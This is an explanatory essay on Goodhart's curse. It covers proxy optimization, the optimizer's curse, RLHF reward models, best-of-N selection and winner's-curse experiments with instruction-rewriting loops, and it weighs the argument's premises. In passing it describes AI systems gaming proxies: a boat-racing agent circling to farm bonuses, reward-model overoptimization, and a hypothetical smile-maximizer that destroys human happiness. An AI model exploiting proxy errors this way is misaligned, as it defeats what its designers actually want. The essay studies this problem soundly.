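# Goodhart's curse: Yudkowsky's Arbital argument about optimizing a proxy, and what later work made of it

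## What Goodhart's curse claims and the ideas it needs

Goodhart's curse is the claim that a powerful agent optimizing a measurable proxy for what its designers want will tend to choose options whose scores overstate their real value, because those options tend to score highest. The harder the agent searches, the more of them it finds. A story on LessWrong about a Soviet shoe factory illustrates the underlying problem. Planners graded the factory on the number of shoes it made, which had been a fair guide to its productivity. The factory was soon making more shoes than before, but they were all tiny and useless.

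Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, coined the name and set out the claim in *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on Arbital, a site that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia but gave up in 2017. The page is undated. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, cites it as "Yudkowsky 2017a", and a reader's comment on it, Mind's *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, is dated 28 October 2017, so the page was written no later than that year. It may be a little older, since LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates Arbital's alignment articles to roughly 2015 to 2017. In February 2025 the LessWrong team announced, in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, that it had moved Arbital's public pages to its own wiki, where readers can now find the text.

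Yudkowsky presents the curse as a cross between two older ideas, Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse. The optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis, is that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." A central bank might notice that some measure of the money supply moved together with spending, and then try to steer spending by holding that measure to a target. Goodhart warned that the link might break down because the bank had begun to use it for control.

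Most people know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That sentence comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audits in British universities. The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* objects that the popular version turns a technical point into an aphorism, and that Goodhart, given his job, could hardly have been arguing against targets in general.

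Yudkowsky gives two illustrations. Suppose a regulator requires banks to hold capital reserves of 3 per cent, and defines reserves in some exact way. Accountants then rearrange balance sheets until as much as possible counts as reserves under that definition, and the ratio becomes a much poorer guide to whether the bank is stable. The second case is IBM, which, he writes, once paid programmers per line of code. Lines of code had never tracked productivity closely, and under such a scheme they track it less closely still. (He gives no source for the IBM story, and it works just as well as a hypothetical.)

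Both wordings of the law predict that the reserve ratio will stop indicating stability, but neither predicts whether banks will end up safer or less safe than they were before the rule. Much of the later confusion about Goodhart's curse comes from treating "the measure has stopped working" as if it meant "the policy has backfired".

The law is also applied well beyond banking. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting as an instance of it. A statistical model overfits when it fits the quirks of the data it learned from, so that it scores well on those data and worse on new ones. The fitting procedure raises the score without anyone gaming it, and part of the increase does not carry over to new data.

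### The proxy, the true value and neutral optimization

V stands for true value, which is what the designers actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. U stands for the proxy, the measure or utility function that the agent optimizes in place of V. (A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.) Where U exceeds V, the proxy overstates the true value, which Yudkowsky calls an upward divergence. He claims that a powerful agent that neutrally optimizes U will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V.

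The word "neutrally" separates the curse from both of Yudkowsky's illustrations of Goodhart's law. The accountants know what the regulator wants and work around it, whereas the agent in Goodhart's curse need not know anything about V and isn't trying to lower it. Yudkowsky compares the agent to a genie who finds the loophole in a wish without being evil. An evil genie would look for outcomes that satisfy the letter of the wish and are as bad as possible for the wisher. The neutral genie looks only for very high values of U, which are unusually likely to be cases where U overestimates V.

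An option's proxy value U is its true value V plus the gap between the two, U = V + (U − V). U can be high because V is high, because the gap is large, or through a combination of the two. Selecting for U alone therefore favors an increase in the gap as much as an equal increase in V.

An agent that maximizes the sum of V and the gap will take an option with a small gap if its V is high enough, so it does not always make the gap as large as it can. How often it takes such options depends on how large V and the gap can each become. Some restatements of the curse are stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. Worley, for example, writes that optimization will "implicitly maximize divergence of the measure from the target value", which is not true in general.

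Optimization pressure is how strongly the agent selects for high U. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a very simple model in which a regulator accepts only states of the world whose proxy value reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold raises the pressure. Another measure of pressure is the number of options the agent compares before picking the best. Yudkowsky expects the curse to worsen as an AI becomes more powerful, because a more powerful AI in effect searches a larger space and so has more chances to encounter an error in U.

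### Reward models

Most experiments that bear on the curse use a proxy from chatbot training. A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Researchers use the word "policy" for the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer to each question.

A language model trained only on a very large body of text writes fluently but is not especially helpful. No one has a formula for helpfulness that a training program could use, but people can say which of two answers to the same question they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these preferences to train the model further.

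Developers first collect a large number of such comparisons. They then train a second network, the reward model, which reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual set-up the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This cycle repeats many times, and people read at most a small fraction of the answers. Some developers also have another AI model make comparisons, but the rest of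 the procedure is the same.

U is the reward model's score, and V is what people would want from the answers if they could judge them properly. U and V can differ for at least two reasons. First, the people who compare answers may choose wrongly, for instance by favouring a confident answer over a correct one. Second, the reward model has learned from a limited set of comparisons, mostly between ordinary answers. The last stage of training pushes the language model towards answers with unusually high scores, which may look unlike anything in that set.

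### Best-of-N and KL divergence

Best-of-N is a simpler way to optimize against a reward model, and experimenters like it because it doesn't require training the language model. The experimenter draws N answers to the same question, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. With N = 1 there is no selection, and the experimenter can increase the optimization pressure by raising N.

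RLHF has no such dial, since it changes the policy itself. To compare the two methods, researchers ask how far each has moved the policy from where it began, and they usually measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀ for the original policy and π for the optimized one. Draw an answer x from the optimized policy, and ask how much likelier it is there than it was originally. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

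KL(π ‖ π₀) = average over x drawn from π of log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the old policy gave an answer from some set once in a thousand tries, the new policy might give only answers from that set, in the same relative proportions. Each of those answers is then a thousand times more likely than before, so the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

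For best-of-N the divergence has a neat closed form. Line up all possible answers by proxy score and give each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). An answer drawn from the original policy is equally likely to land anywhere on this line. The best of N draws lands near the top, and its density at position u is N·u^(N−1). The logarithm of that density is log N + (N−1)·log u. For the highest of N draws, log u averages −1/N. Putting the pieces together gives

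KL = log N − (N−1)/N

The formula is exact when no two answers have the same score, and with ties it gives an upper limit. For N = 8,192 it gives about 8.0 nats, roughly the divergence of a policy that answers only from the top 1/3,000 of the original distribution. At large N, doubling the number of answers to write and score adds only about 0.7 nats, so the computation best-of-N needs grows quickly as the divergence increases.

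KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, but not in which direction. A policy can move a long way without raising the proxy U at all, and two methods that have both reached 8 nats may not have optimized U equally hard. KL divergence remains the common measure mainly because researchers can compute it for very different methods.

### Three claims of different strength

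People who invoke Goodhart's curse may mean any of three things. Suppose a language model's answers, without selection, are worth an average of 5 points to their readers, and an optimizer picks one that the proxy scores at 9 on the same scale.

The weakest claim is disappointment: V is lower than U promised. The answer turns out to be worth 7. That is less than 9, but the readers are still better off than they would have been with an average answer. In the basic model of Manheim and Garrabrant the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, and among options with a high proxy score the true value is predictably below the score. It is also higher than it would have been without selection. Disappointment by itself is therefore no argument against optimizing, only against believing the number. (It also presupposes a common scale. Raw reward-model scores have none, because adding the same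 constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, so an experimenter has to calibrate U against V before "less than promised" means anything.)

A stronger claim is that V ends no better than it would have been without optimization, in which case the answer is worth 5. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of this, a teacher changes her pupils' test scores, which raises their marks without teaching them anything more.

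Harm is stronger still, since V ends below where it started, at 3, say. The standard example is the bounty on cobras in colonial India, where people supposedly bred snakes for the reward, leaving more cobras than before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". Worley reports a similar case from French-colonial Hanoi, where the authorities paid for rat tails, and rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

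Yudkowsky's page moves between these claims. In saying that optimizing U leads to places where V is lower than U, he claims only disappointment. But he clearly means extreme harm when he writes that powerful optimization is liable to "blow up" any error in the definition of the utility function, and adds in a note that we would regard such things as errors in retrospect "if we survived". Getting from disappointment to harm requires premises about how large the errors in U can become and what values V takes where they are largest.

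More recent mathematical work uses its own terms for the stronger outcomes, and they do not match these three exactly. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls the regime weak when the correlation between U and V fades to zero among the highest-scoring options, so that optimization becomes useless, and strong when further optimization lowers the expected V. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines the strong case more drastically, as V approaching its minimum as the threshold on U rises. This second definition implies harm from almost any starting point. The first does not, because it compares more optimization with somewhat less, whereas no gain and harm both compare the result with no optimization at all. For example, V might climb from 5 to 8 as optimization pressure rises, then fall to 6 while U keeps increasing. Machine-learning researchers call that decline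 overoptimization. The designer should have stopped sooner but has still done better than by not optimizing at all.

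## The optimizer's curse: why the best-looking option disappoints

Noisy estimates and a habit of picking the highest one are enough to cause disappointment, even if nobody games the measure and it is right on average for every option. A simple auction shows how this happens.

Suppose an object is worth $10 to every bidder, but none of them knows this, and each bids their own estimate. Every estimate is $10 plus a random error, as likely to be $2 too high as $2 too low, so each bidder is right on average. The winner is whoever made the largest upward error. If there are five bidders and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $2 (about two-thirds fall within $2 of zero), the winning bid averages $12.33, so a winner who pays that bid loses $2.33 on average. Yudkowsky's Arbital page uses an auction like this to introduce the winner's curse. When a contract goes to the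 lowest bidder, the winner has probably underestimated the costs for the same reason.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) extends the problem from auctions to a single decision-maker. An analyst estimates the value of several investments, and an executive picks the one with the highest estimate. There are no rival bidders, but the options compete with one another, and overestimating an option's value makes it more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The actual estimate might come from a $50,000 consulting job, while finding the true value might cost millions.

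The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". J. Richard Harrison and James March wrote about "postdecision surprises" in 1984, and Smith and Winkler adopted their term for the difference between an option's actual value and the analyst's estimate. A negative surprise is a disappointment. *The Optimizer’s Curse* also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on biased revenue estimates for investment projects and a 1971 article on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in a petroleum journal. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer’s curse*, recalls that he and two colleagues independently developed much the same idea and published it in 2007. He counts three works that have cited their paper since, and partly blames its title, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees".

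### Why unbiased estimates become biased

Write Uᵢ for the estimate of option i and Vᵢ for its true value. Each estimate is unbiased, so over many repetitions Uᵢ averages out at Vᵢ. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then

U_a − V_a ≥ U_a − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b

The first step holds because V_b is at least as large as V_a, and the second because U_a is at least as large as U_b. Which option is b depends only on the true values, so U_b − V_b averages zero over the noise, and U_a − V_a must average zero or more. The latter average is strictly positive unless the truly best option gets the top estimate (or ties for it) every time. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse* (2019) gives this proof, which works for error distributions of any shape and doesn't require the errors to be independent.

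An unbiased estimate is correct on average for an option chosen before the estimates are seen. This need not be true of the option that looks best, because errors in the estimates help determine which option that is.

The result also follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies the inequality to programs that choose the decision with the lowest average cost in a sample of past data. That decision's cost in the sample understates its cost on new data, and the paper relates this bias to overfitting.

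### How large the disappointment is

In the simplest case, n options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from the same bell curve with mean 0. The expected disappointment is then the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by the expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Options compared (n) | Expected maximum | √(2 ln n) |
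|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column explains the slow growth. The chance that a normal error exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−x²/2). The largest of n errors lies near the point where that chance is 1 in n, which gives x²/2 ≈ ln n, or x ≈ √(2 ln n). The approximation is always too high and is poor for small n, but it has the right shape. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only about 1.6 standard deviations. (With errors whose extreme values are commoner than on a bell curve, the growth can be much faster.)

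Equal true values are the worst case for a given amount of noise. If one option is far better than the rest, it usually wins on merit, and its own estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and noise with a standard deviation of 1. The numbers they printed were wrong, as a reader at a consulting firm noticed, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”*, replaced them. With Δ = 1 the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 where the original had 0.22. With Δ = 2 the chooser is right 92 per cent of the time and the disappointment is 0.21, about four times the printed 0.05. So the curse fades more slowly than readers of the 2006 paper would think. (Ben-Haim's notes of 2019 still reproduce the uncorrected figures.)

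The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share the same errors. Take two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by an amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the chosen estimate is too high by d/2 on average. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, choosing between them adds no bias, and the average error is zero. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the chosen estimate is too high by d every time. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in most practical cases. For example, estimates for several ways of developing an oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil there is.

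Unlike an auction, which has a definite number of bids, an optimizer need not list its options. Yudkowsky points out that a program also selects from a very large space when it improves a design by small steps, each in the direction where the estimated value rises fastest. If the estimate contains upward errors, the steps lead towards them. For this kind of search, n doesn't count anything, but the table still roughly shows the effect of searching more widely.

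### Ten actions with unequal noise

The noise so far has been the same for every option, but it differs between options in an example on Yudkowsky's page. Five actions are each worth 10, and the chooser estimates their values with noise of standard deviation 2. Five others are each worth −20, and the chooser estimates their values with noise of standard deviation 100.

The best of the five good estimates averages 10 + 2 × 1.16, or about 12.3. The probability that a single bad action's estimate stays below 12.3 is about 0.627, because 12.3 is only a third of a standard deviation above −20. The probability that all five stay below it is 0.627⁵, or about 0.097, so the chooser takes a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. The chosen action's estimate averages about 99, but its actual value averages about −17, compared with −5 for picking one of the ten at random.

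This bears on an old disagreement about how bad the curse is. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019), a LessWrong post, presents it as a reason why trying harder to get what you want can leave you with less of it. A commenter replied that optimizers end up disappointed but still do better on average than people who don't optimize, though he wasn't sure exactly what assumptions about the errors this required. One sufficient assumption is that the errors are independent and come from the same distribution. A better option then always has a better chance of getting the top estimate, so choosing the highest estimate can't be worse on average than choosing at random. Gelman's description of the curse as an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision also fits this case. In the example of the ten actions, where the noise is unequal, the noisiest options dominate the top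 of the ranking, and if they are also the worst, optimization does harm.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give an identity that separates the two kinds of damage. The gap between the winner's estimated and true values is the sum of the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option, and the exaggeration, which is the winner's estimate minus the best option's true value. In the ten-action example, the winner was estimated at 99 but was worth −17, a gap of 116. The regret is 27, because the best option was worth 10. The other 89 is exaggeration, which would matter only to someone who had relied on the forecast.

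### The Bayesian correction, and how it fails

Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, a probability distribution for what options of this kind are usually worth. Each estimate then moves towards the prior mean, and noisier estimates move further. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

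E[V | U] = m + w(U − m), with w = s² / (s² + σ²)

The weight w is near 1 when the noise is small compared with the real variation between options, and near 0 when the noise is much larger than that variation. The analyst then chooses the option with the highest corrected value. If the prior and the noise figures are right, the optimizer's curse disappears. The corrected value is the average of V given all the estimates, and the analyst chooses using only those estimates, so choosing the highest adds no information and cannot introduce a bias.

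For the ten actions, a reasonable prior has mean −5 and standard deviation 15, which are the actual mean and spread of the ten true values. The best bad action typically has an estimate of about 96. Its weight is 225/(225 + 10,000), or 0.022, and its corrected value is −5 + 0.022 × 101, about −3. A good action with an estimate of 12 has a weight of 0.98 and stays at 11.7. The good action wins comfortably. To overturn the result a bad action would need an estimate of around 770, nearly eight standard deviations above its true value. (The −3 is still much too generous to an action worth −20, because the prior pools good actions with bad, but the order comes out right.)

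The remedy changes the choice here only because some estimates are noisier than others. When all the estimates are equally noisy, w is the same for each, so they all shrink by the same proportion and their ranking doesn't change. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong post that recommends the method, observed that the correction will usually lower the forecast without changing the decision. Others asked where the prior would come from. One commenter thought that at worst the procedure would mask old mistakes.

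Yudkowsky shares that worry and states it more sharply. The correction assumes that the prior and the variance estimates are right, and a search over a wide enough space will tend to find the places where they are wrong. Suppose the analyst believes that the noise in the bad actions' estimates is 10, when it is really 100. The weight rises to 225/325, or 0.69, and the bad action with an estimate of 96 now gets a corrected value of 65, which easily beats the good action. The table shows the effect of several such beliefs, with the true noise at 100 throughout.

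| Noise the analyst believes in | Corrected value of a bad action estimated at 96 | How often the chooser takes a bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | −3 | practically never |
| 50 | 3 | 7% |
| 30 | 15 | 58% |
| 10 | 65 | 88% |
| No correction at all | 96 | 90% |

A wrong prior can also make the bad action look best. If the analyst gets the noise right but thinks true values vary with a standard deviation of 100 instead of 15, the bad action is estimated at about 46 and again ranks first.

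*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* claims that correcting without perfect information only moves the distortion from the estimates into the corrections. That is too pessimistic with ten options, where an analyst who is wrong about the noise by a factor of two still cuts the rate of bad choices from 90 per cent to 7 per cent. But the benefit of correcting depends on the number of options. If the number of bad actions rises from five to a hundred, with the same prior and the same mistaken belief that the noise is 50, the analyst chooses a bad action about three-quarters of the time. Errors about only a few actions can also defeat the correction. If the analyst judges the noise correctly for almost every bad action but puts it at 10 for ten of them, one of those ten will rank first about 99 per cent of the time.

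Yudkowsky lists several conditions, any one of which would make it safe to reason about a large space of options. The chooser could have very precise estimates, or a good prior and accurate knowledge of the noise. The errors could be mostly shared between the options, or the best options could be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Language models have recently made it fairly easy to test whether a real system meets any of these conditions.

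### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

Some AI systems improve themselves by revising the written instruction they work from. A language model proposes new versions, tries each on a set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026), Hu and Tang measured how far the winning scores in such loops overstate the real improvement.

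They used small Qwen models, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by what the customer wants (Banking77), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction. In every round the model saw the current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 questions, which stayed the same from round to round. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 other questions that the loop never used for selection. U is accuracy on the selection set and V is accuracy on questions in general, for which the 600 are a good stand-in. The goal is the same in both cases, so any gap between them comes from the luck of the draw. (Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure regressional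 Goodhart.)

The main study covered four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each design. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. With 16 selection questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on the 600 questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. This drop roughly matches the theory, since using sixteen times as many questions cuts the standard deviation of a score to a quarter.

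Hu and Tang also tried to predict the size of the effect. Their formula multiplies the spread of the measured scores by 1.03, the expected maximum of four normal draws, and by the share of the spread that is noise. They tested it on the first round of each run, before the loop had reused any questions, and adjusted for the loop keeping only versions that appear to be improvements. At 16 questions, the average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the formula predicted 9.0. The close match is partly luck. On Banking77 the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and for the smaller model on TREC it was 1.9 against 5.9, with only a handful of cases in each. Hu and Tang claim only that the formula agrees with the results on average.

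The loops' real gains varied widely. On TREC, real accuracy rose by about 14 points even in the runs with 16 questions, though the reported gain was larger. On Banking77, the smaller model's selection score rose by 12.5 points, but its real accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it began, a difference too small to tell from zero. Three earlier, exploratory runs had shown a larger decline there, but it was not statistically significant either, and the main study did not reproduce it. The experiment therefore gives solid evidence of disappointment and one case of no gain, but no reliable case of harm. The lack of reliable harm is perhaps surprising, because in the exploratory runs only 4 to 39 per cent of the versions proposed after the first round improved on the instruction they were meant to replace.

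Hu and Tang built a rule on the same principle as the Bayesian remedy. It shrank each measured improvement using a prior from pilot runs and accepted a new version only if the shrunken improvement was still above zero. Over whole runs with 16 questions, this rule ended 2.1 points behind simply keeping whatever scored best, with a margin of error that just includes zero. A second rule chose the winner on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half. It ended 1.6 points behind, well within the noise. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, where it gave up 7 points of real improvement with the smaller model and 12 with the larger.

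These rules did improve single decisions when the questions were fresh, so reuse of the selection set is probably the cause. Hu and Tang suggest that because the current instruction was chosen on the same 16 questions, partly through luck, the next candidate must beat an inflated score. Simple acceptance therefore already has a hidden safety margin, and a rule that adds another may reject real improvements. Their data fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly. The result also matches a finding by Berman and colleagues, who simulated two-way experiments with equal noise in both arms. No single correction was best for every purpose, and picking the arm with the highest uncorrected average worked well for choosing the better one, so a rule that gives a more accurate estimate may not improve the choice.

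GEPA, a published program for improving instructions, also overstated its gains, as Hu and Tang's own loops did. It picks its final version by the score on a validation set. When that set had 16 questions, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, where the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77, where the real gain was about 1. GEPA's developers report separate test results, so this problem does not affect their published figures. All the models in the study were small by current standards, and the tasks had clear right answers. Hu and Tang did not test longer tasks such as programming.

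They advise setting aside 64 questions that play no part in selection, and scoring the first and latest instructions on them. This removes the average bias from the reported gain, because errors in the new scores did not affect which instruction was selected. A single estimate is still off by about 6 points. The method works because the fresh questions measure what the loop is meant to improve. If the goal itself were defined wrongly, new questions scored under the same definition would repeat the error.

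## The argument step by step, and the objections to each step

Goodhart's curse mostly concerns agents whose goal is itself slightly wrong. Yudkowsky doesn't number his premises, but the argument needs four of them:

1. There is a true value V, which gives every option a worth.
2. The agent chooses the option with the highest U.
3. U differs from V by an error that varies from option to option.
4. The search is wide enough to reach options where the error is large and upward.

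The conclusion is that the chosen option is probably one where U overstates V.

The variation in premise 3 is essential. If U were too high by 50 for every option, it would still rank the options exactly as V does, and the agent would pick the best one. The size of the errors matters too. Let a be the option with the highest U, b the option that is truly best, and e the error U − V. Since U_a is at least as large as U_b,

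V_b − V_a ≤ e_a − e_b

The left side is what the designers lose by following the proxy. If no error is larger than ε in either direction, the loss is at most 2ε, however powerful the agent is and however many options it compares. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere is therefore safe to maximize. Goodhart's curse is a risk when the proxy is badly wrong somewhere, even if only in a few places.

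The inequality also doesn't prove that U overstates the value of the chosen option. When the agent passes over the best option for a worse one, the error must be larger at the chosen option than at the best one. But both errors could be negative, in which case U understates the chosen option's value. If the errors are random noise that averages zero for every option, the optimizer's curse applies, and U overstates the chosen option's value on average. This isn't guaranteed when the error comes from a mistake in the goal.

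### How much the premises support

Given some such assumption about the errors, the premises support disappointment, the weakest of the three claims made in the name of Goodhart's curse, but not the claims that optimization achieves nothing or that it does harm. Yudkowsky's Arbital page gives a counterexample, which it credits to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose U and V both follow bell curves and are positively correlated, and only U is observable. With a correlation of 0.5, an option 4 standard deviations above average on U is, on average, 2 standard deviations above average on V. This is half of what U indicated, but still an excellent result, and no other way of choosing based on U does better. All four premises hold here, since the errors vary without limit and a wide search finds large ones.

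Optimization achieves nothing only if error accounts for practically all of the increase in U among the top-scoring options. For it to do harm, V at those options must also be lower than it was at the designers' starting point.

Yudkowsky's example of harm is an AI that learns to maximize smiles (U) as a stand-in for happiness (V). The highest possible number of smiles comes from filling space with molecular smiley faces, which involve no happiness. An AI that maximized happiness among living people would also produce more smiles than there are now, though perhaps only a 10⁻³⁰ fraction of the possible total. So maximizing V raises U, even though maximizing U destroys V. Yudkowsky guesses that U has many separate peaks, one of which coincides with the peak of V but is far lower than the highest peak, where V is low. He admits that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written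 out in a convincing way".

### Errors that more data does not remove

Repeating a measurement reduces its noise but does not correct a mistake in the definition of the goal. Suppose option A is worth 10 and its score under the agent's goal is also 10. Option B is worth 2, but a loophole in the definition gives it a score of 14. The agent can measure these scores only with noise of standard deviation 10. After one measurement of each, it picks B about 61 per cent of the time. After a hundred measurements of each, the noise in the averages has fallen to 1, and it picks B 99.8 per cent of the time, so better information has made it more reliable at finding the loophole. Similarly, counting smiles more accurately does not bring the smile-maximizer any closer to happiness.

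Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show mathematically how large such a persistent error can be without showing up in the usual checks. They consider an analyst who must choose a treatment level t between 0 and 1, such as a drug dose. The true outcome rises linearly from 0 to a peak at some level t₀, then falls linearly back to 0 at t = 1. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free past data in which every dose was equally common. The analyst's only mistake is to fit a straight line through zero, U = βt, to this outcome.

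If the peak outcome is y, least squares gives a slope of

β = (1 + t₀)y / 2

The line rises all the way, so the predicted best dose is t = 1. The promised outcome there is (1 + t₀)y/2, and the real outcome is 0. The mean squared error of the line over the past data is ε(4 − ε)y²/12, where ε = 1 − t₀ is the width of the stretch beyond the peak. It goes to zero as that stretch narrows. With a peak outcome of 100, the figures are:

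| Dose with the best true outcome (t₀) | Typical prediction error on past data | Outcome promised at t = 1 | Outcome delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5.8 | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1.8 | 99.95 | 0 |

The more accurate the model is on past data, the higher the outcome it predicts, but the actual outcome is zero every time. Doses picked at random would have produced 50 on average, so using the model does harm as well as falling short of its prediction.

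Splitting the data doesn't help. Suppose the analyst uses one half to choose the dose and fits a new model to the other half to evaluate it. With unlimited data, the second line is identical to the first, so it predicts the same outcome at the chosen dose. A real test would use outcomes from patients who received a dose close to 1, much as Hu and Tang scored the selected instruction itself on new questions.

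Bastani and colleagues concede that, in practice, a tiny change in dose is unlikely to make the outcome collapse. They needed such a sudden drop only because their example has a single dimension. Real decisions involve many characteristics of many people, so there can be far more rare combinations where a model is wrong.

Using a model flexible enough to contain the truth does not help either. In a second example, nearly all refugees in the records went to town B and very few to town A. Their employment depends on a personal characteristic x, not on the town. Since almost everyone was in B, the records barely show whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a standard method that favours small coefficients, splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. The fitted model then predicts that people with low x would do better in A. An optimizer sends them there and reports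 a gain of about 0.2 times the true effect of x, though the real gain is zero. The example can be arranged so that the false gain persists even as the records grow and the model's prediction error goes to zero.

The example is a simplified version of a real problem. Agencies that resettle refugees have used algorithms to choose a city for each person, and published studies estimated that this would raise employment by 22 to 75 per cent. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation with 43 locations and 33,000 past refugees, closely modelled on one of those studies. In it, a person's chance of getting a job depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them. Since every location was full, no reassignment could raise the overall employment rate. Yet the original study's method produced an estimated gain of about 60 per cent, and two other kinds of model produced smaller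 false gains.

Part of the 60 per cent is probably ordinary noise, because the model behind it was unstable and the false gain shrank when other models, trained on resampled data, did the evaluation. The clearest parallel to the tent is LASSO, a stable type of model. Its false gain was just as large when versions trained on resampled data did the evaluation, because each version made the same errors.

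The simulation doesn't show that the real placement algorithms fail. Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to the original researchers before publishing it, and one of the groups has since found gains using estimates that don't rely on a predictive model. But the faulty method is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from data-driven decisions, 53 used it.

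In all these cases the error lies in a model of the world, and real outcomes would eventually reveal it. An error in the goal is harder to detect. Agencies count how many refugees have jobs after 90 days because refugees' welfare is hard to track, and even a perfect evaluation of the algorithm would not measure the difference between employment and welfare.

### The genie and the rocket

The tent example helps explain Yudkowsky's image of a genie who seeks out loopholes without being evil. The rule "pick the dose with the highest predicted outcome" has no intentions, yet it selects a dose as bad as any available. An evil genie trying to do as much damage as possible while appearing to help would recommend the same dose. Screening an agent for hostile intentions would therefore miss the problem, because the argument doesn't rely on any.

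He also writes that alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is hard in the way that rocket engineering is hard, because "enormous pressures will break things that don't break in less extreme engineering domains". If the analyst with a peak at 0.99 could prescribe doses only up to 0.99, the straight line would recommend 0.99, which delivers the full 100. Allowing the last hundredth of the range turns the best possible result into the worst, because the search then reaches a flaw that the line had all along.

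The comparison illustrates premise 4 but doesn't establish it. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere won't fail however hard it is optimized, and some searches have no bad region to reach. Charlie Steiner contrasts two computer games in *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts about AI systems that learn human values. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to drive in a circle and collect the same three bonuses repeatedly, crashing and on fire, without ever finishing the race. In the Atari game Breakout, rewarding points works well even when the agent plays far better than any human.

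The proxy isn't perfect in Breakout either. Bricks at the back score more points, so the agent goes for them first even if people would rather see the round finished quickly. But the agent can only move a paddle, and no way of moving it both scores well and has terrible results. Steiner doesn't think this success will carry over to complicated agents in the real world, which have many more options and whose goals are much harder to write down.

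### Whether people have a single V

Steiner objects mainly to the first premise. People are physical systems, and nobody can read a utility function off a brain. To work out what a person wants, an observer has to decide which parts of the world count as the person, what to do when the person says different things on different days, and how to extend everyday preferences to situations nobody has faced. Different decisions give different answers, none of them uniquely correct. A committee whose members want incompatible things presents the same difficulty on a larger scale.

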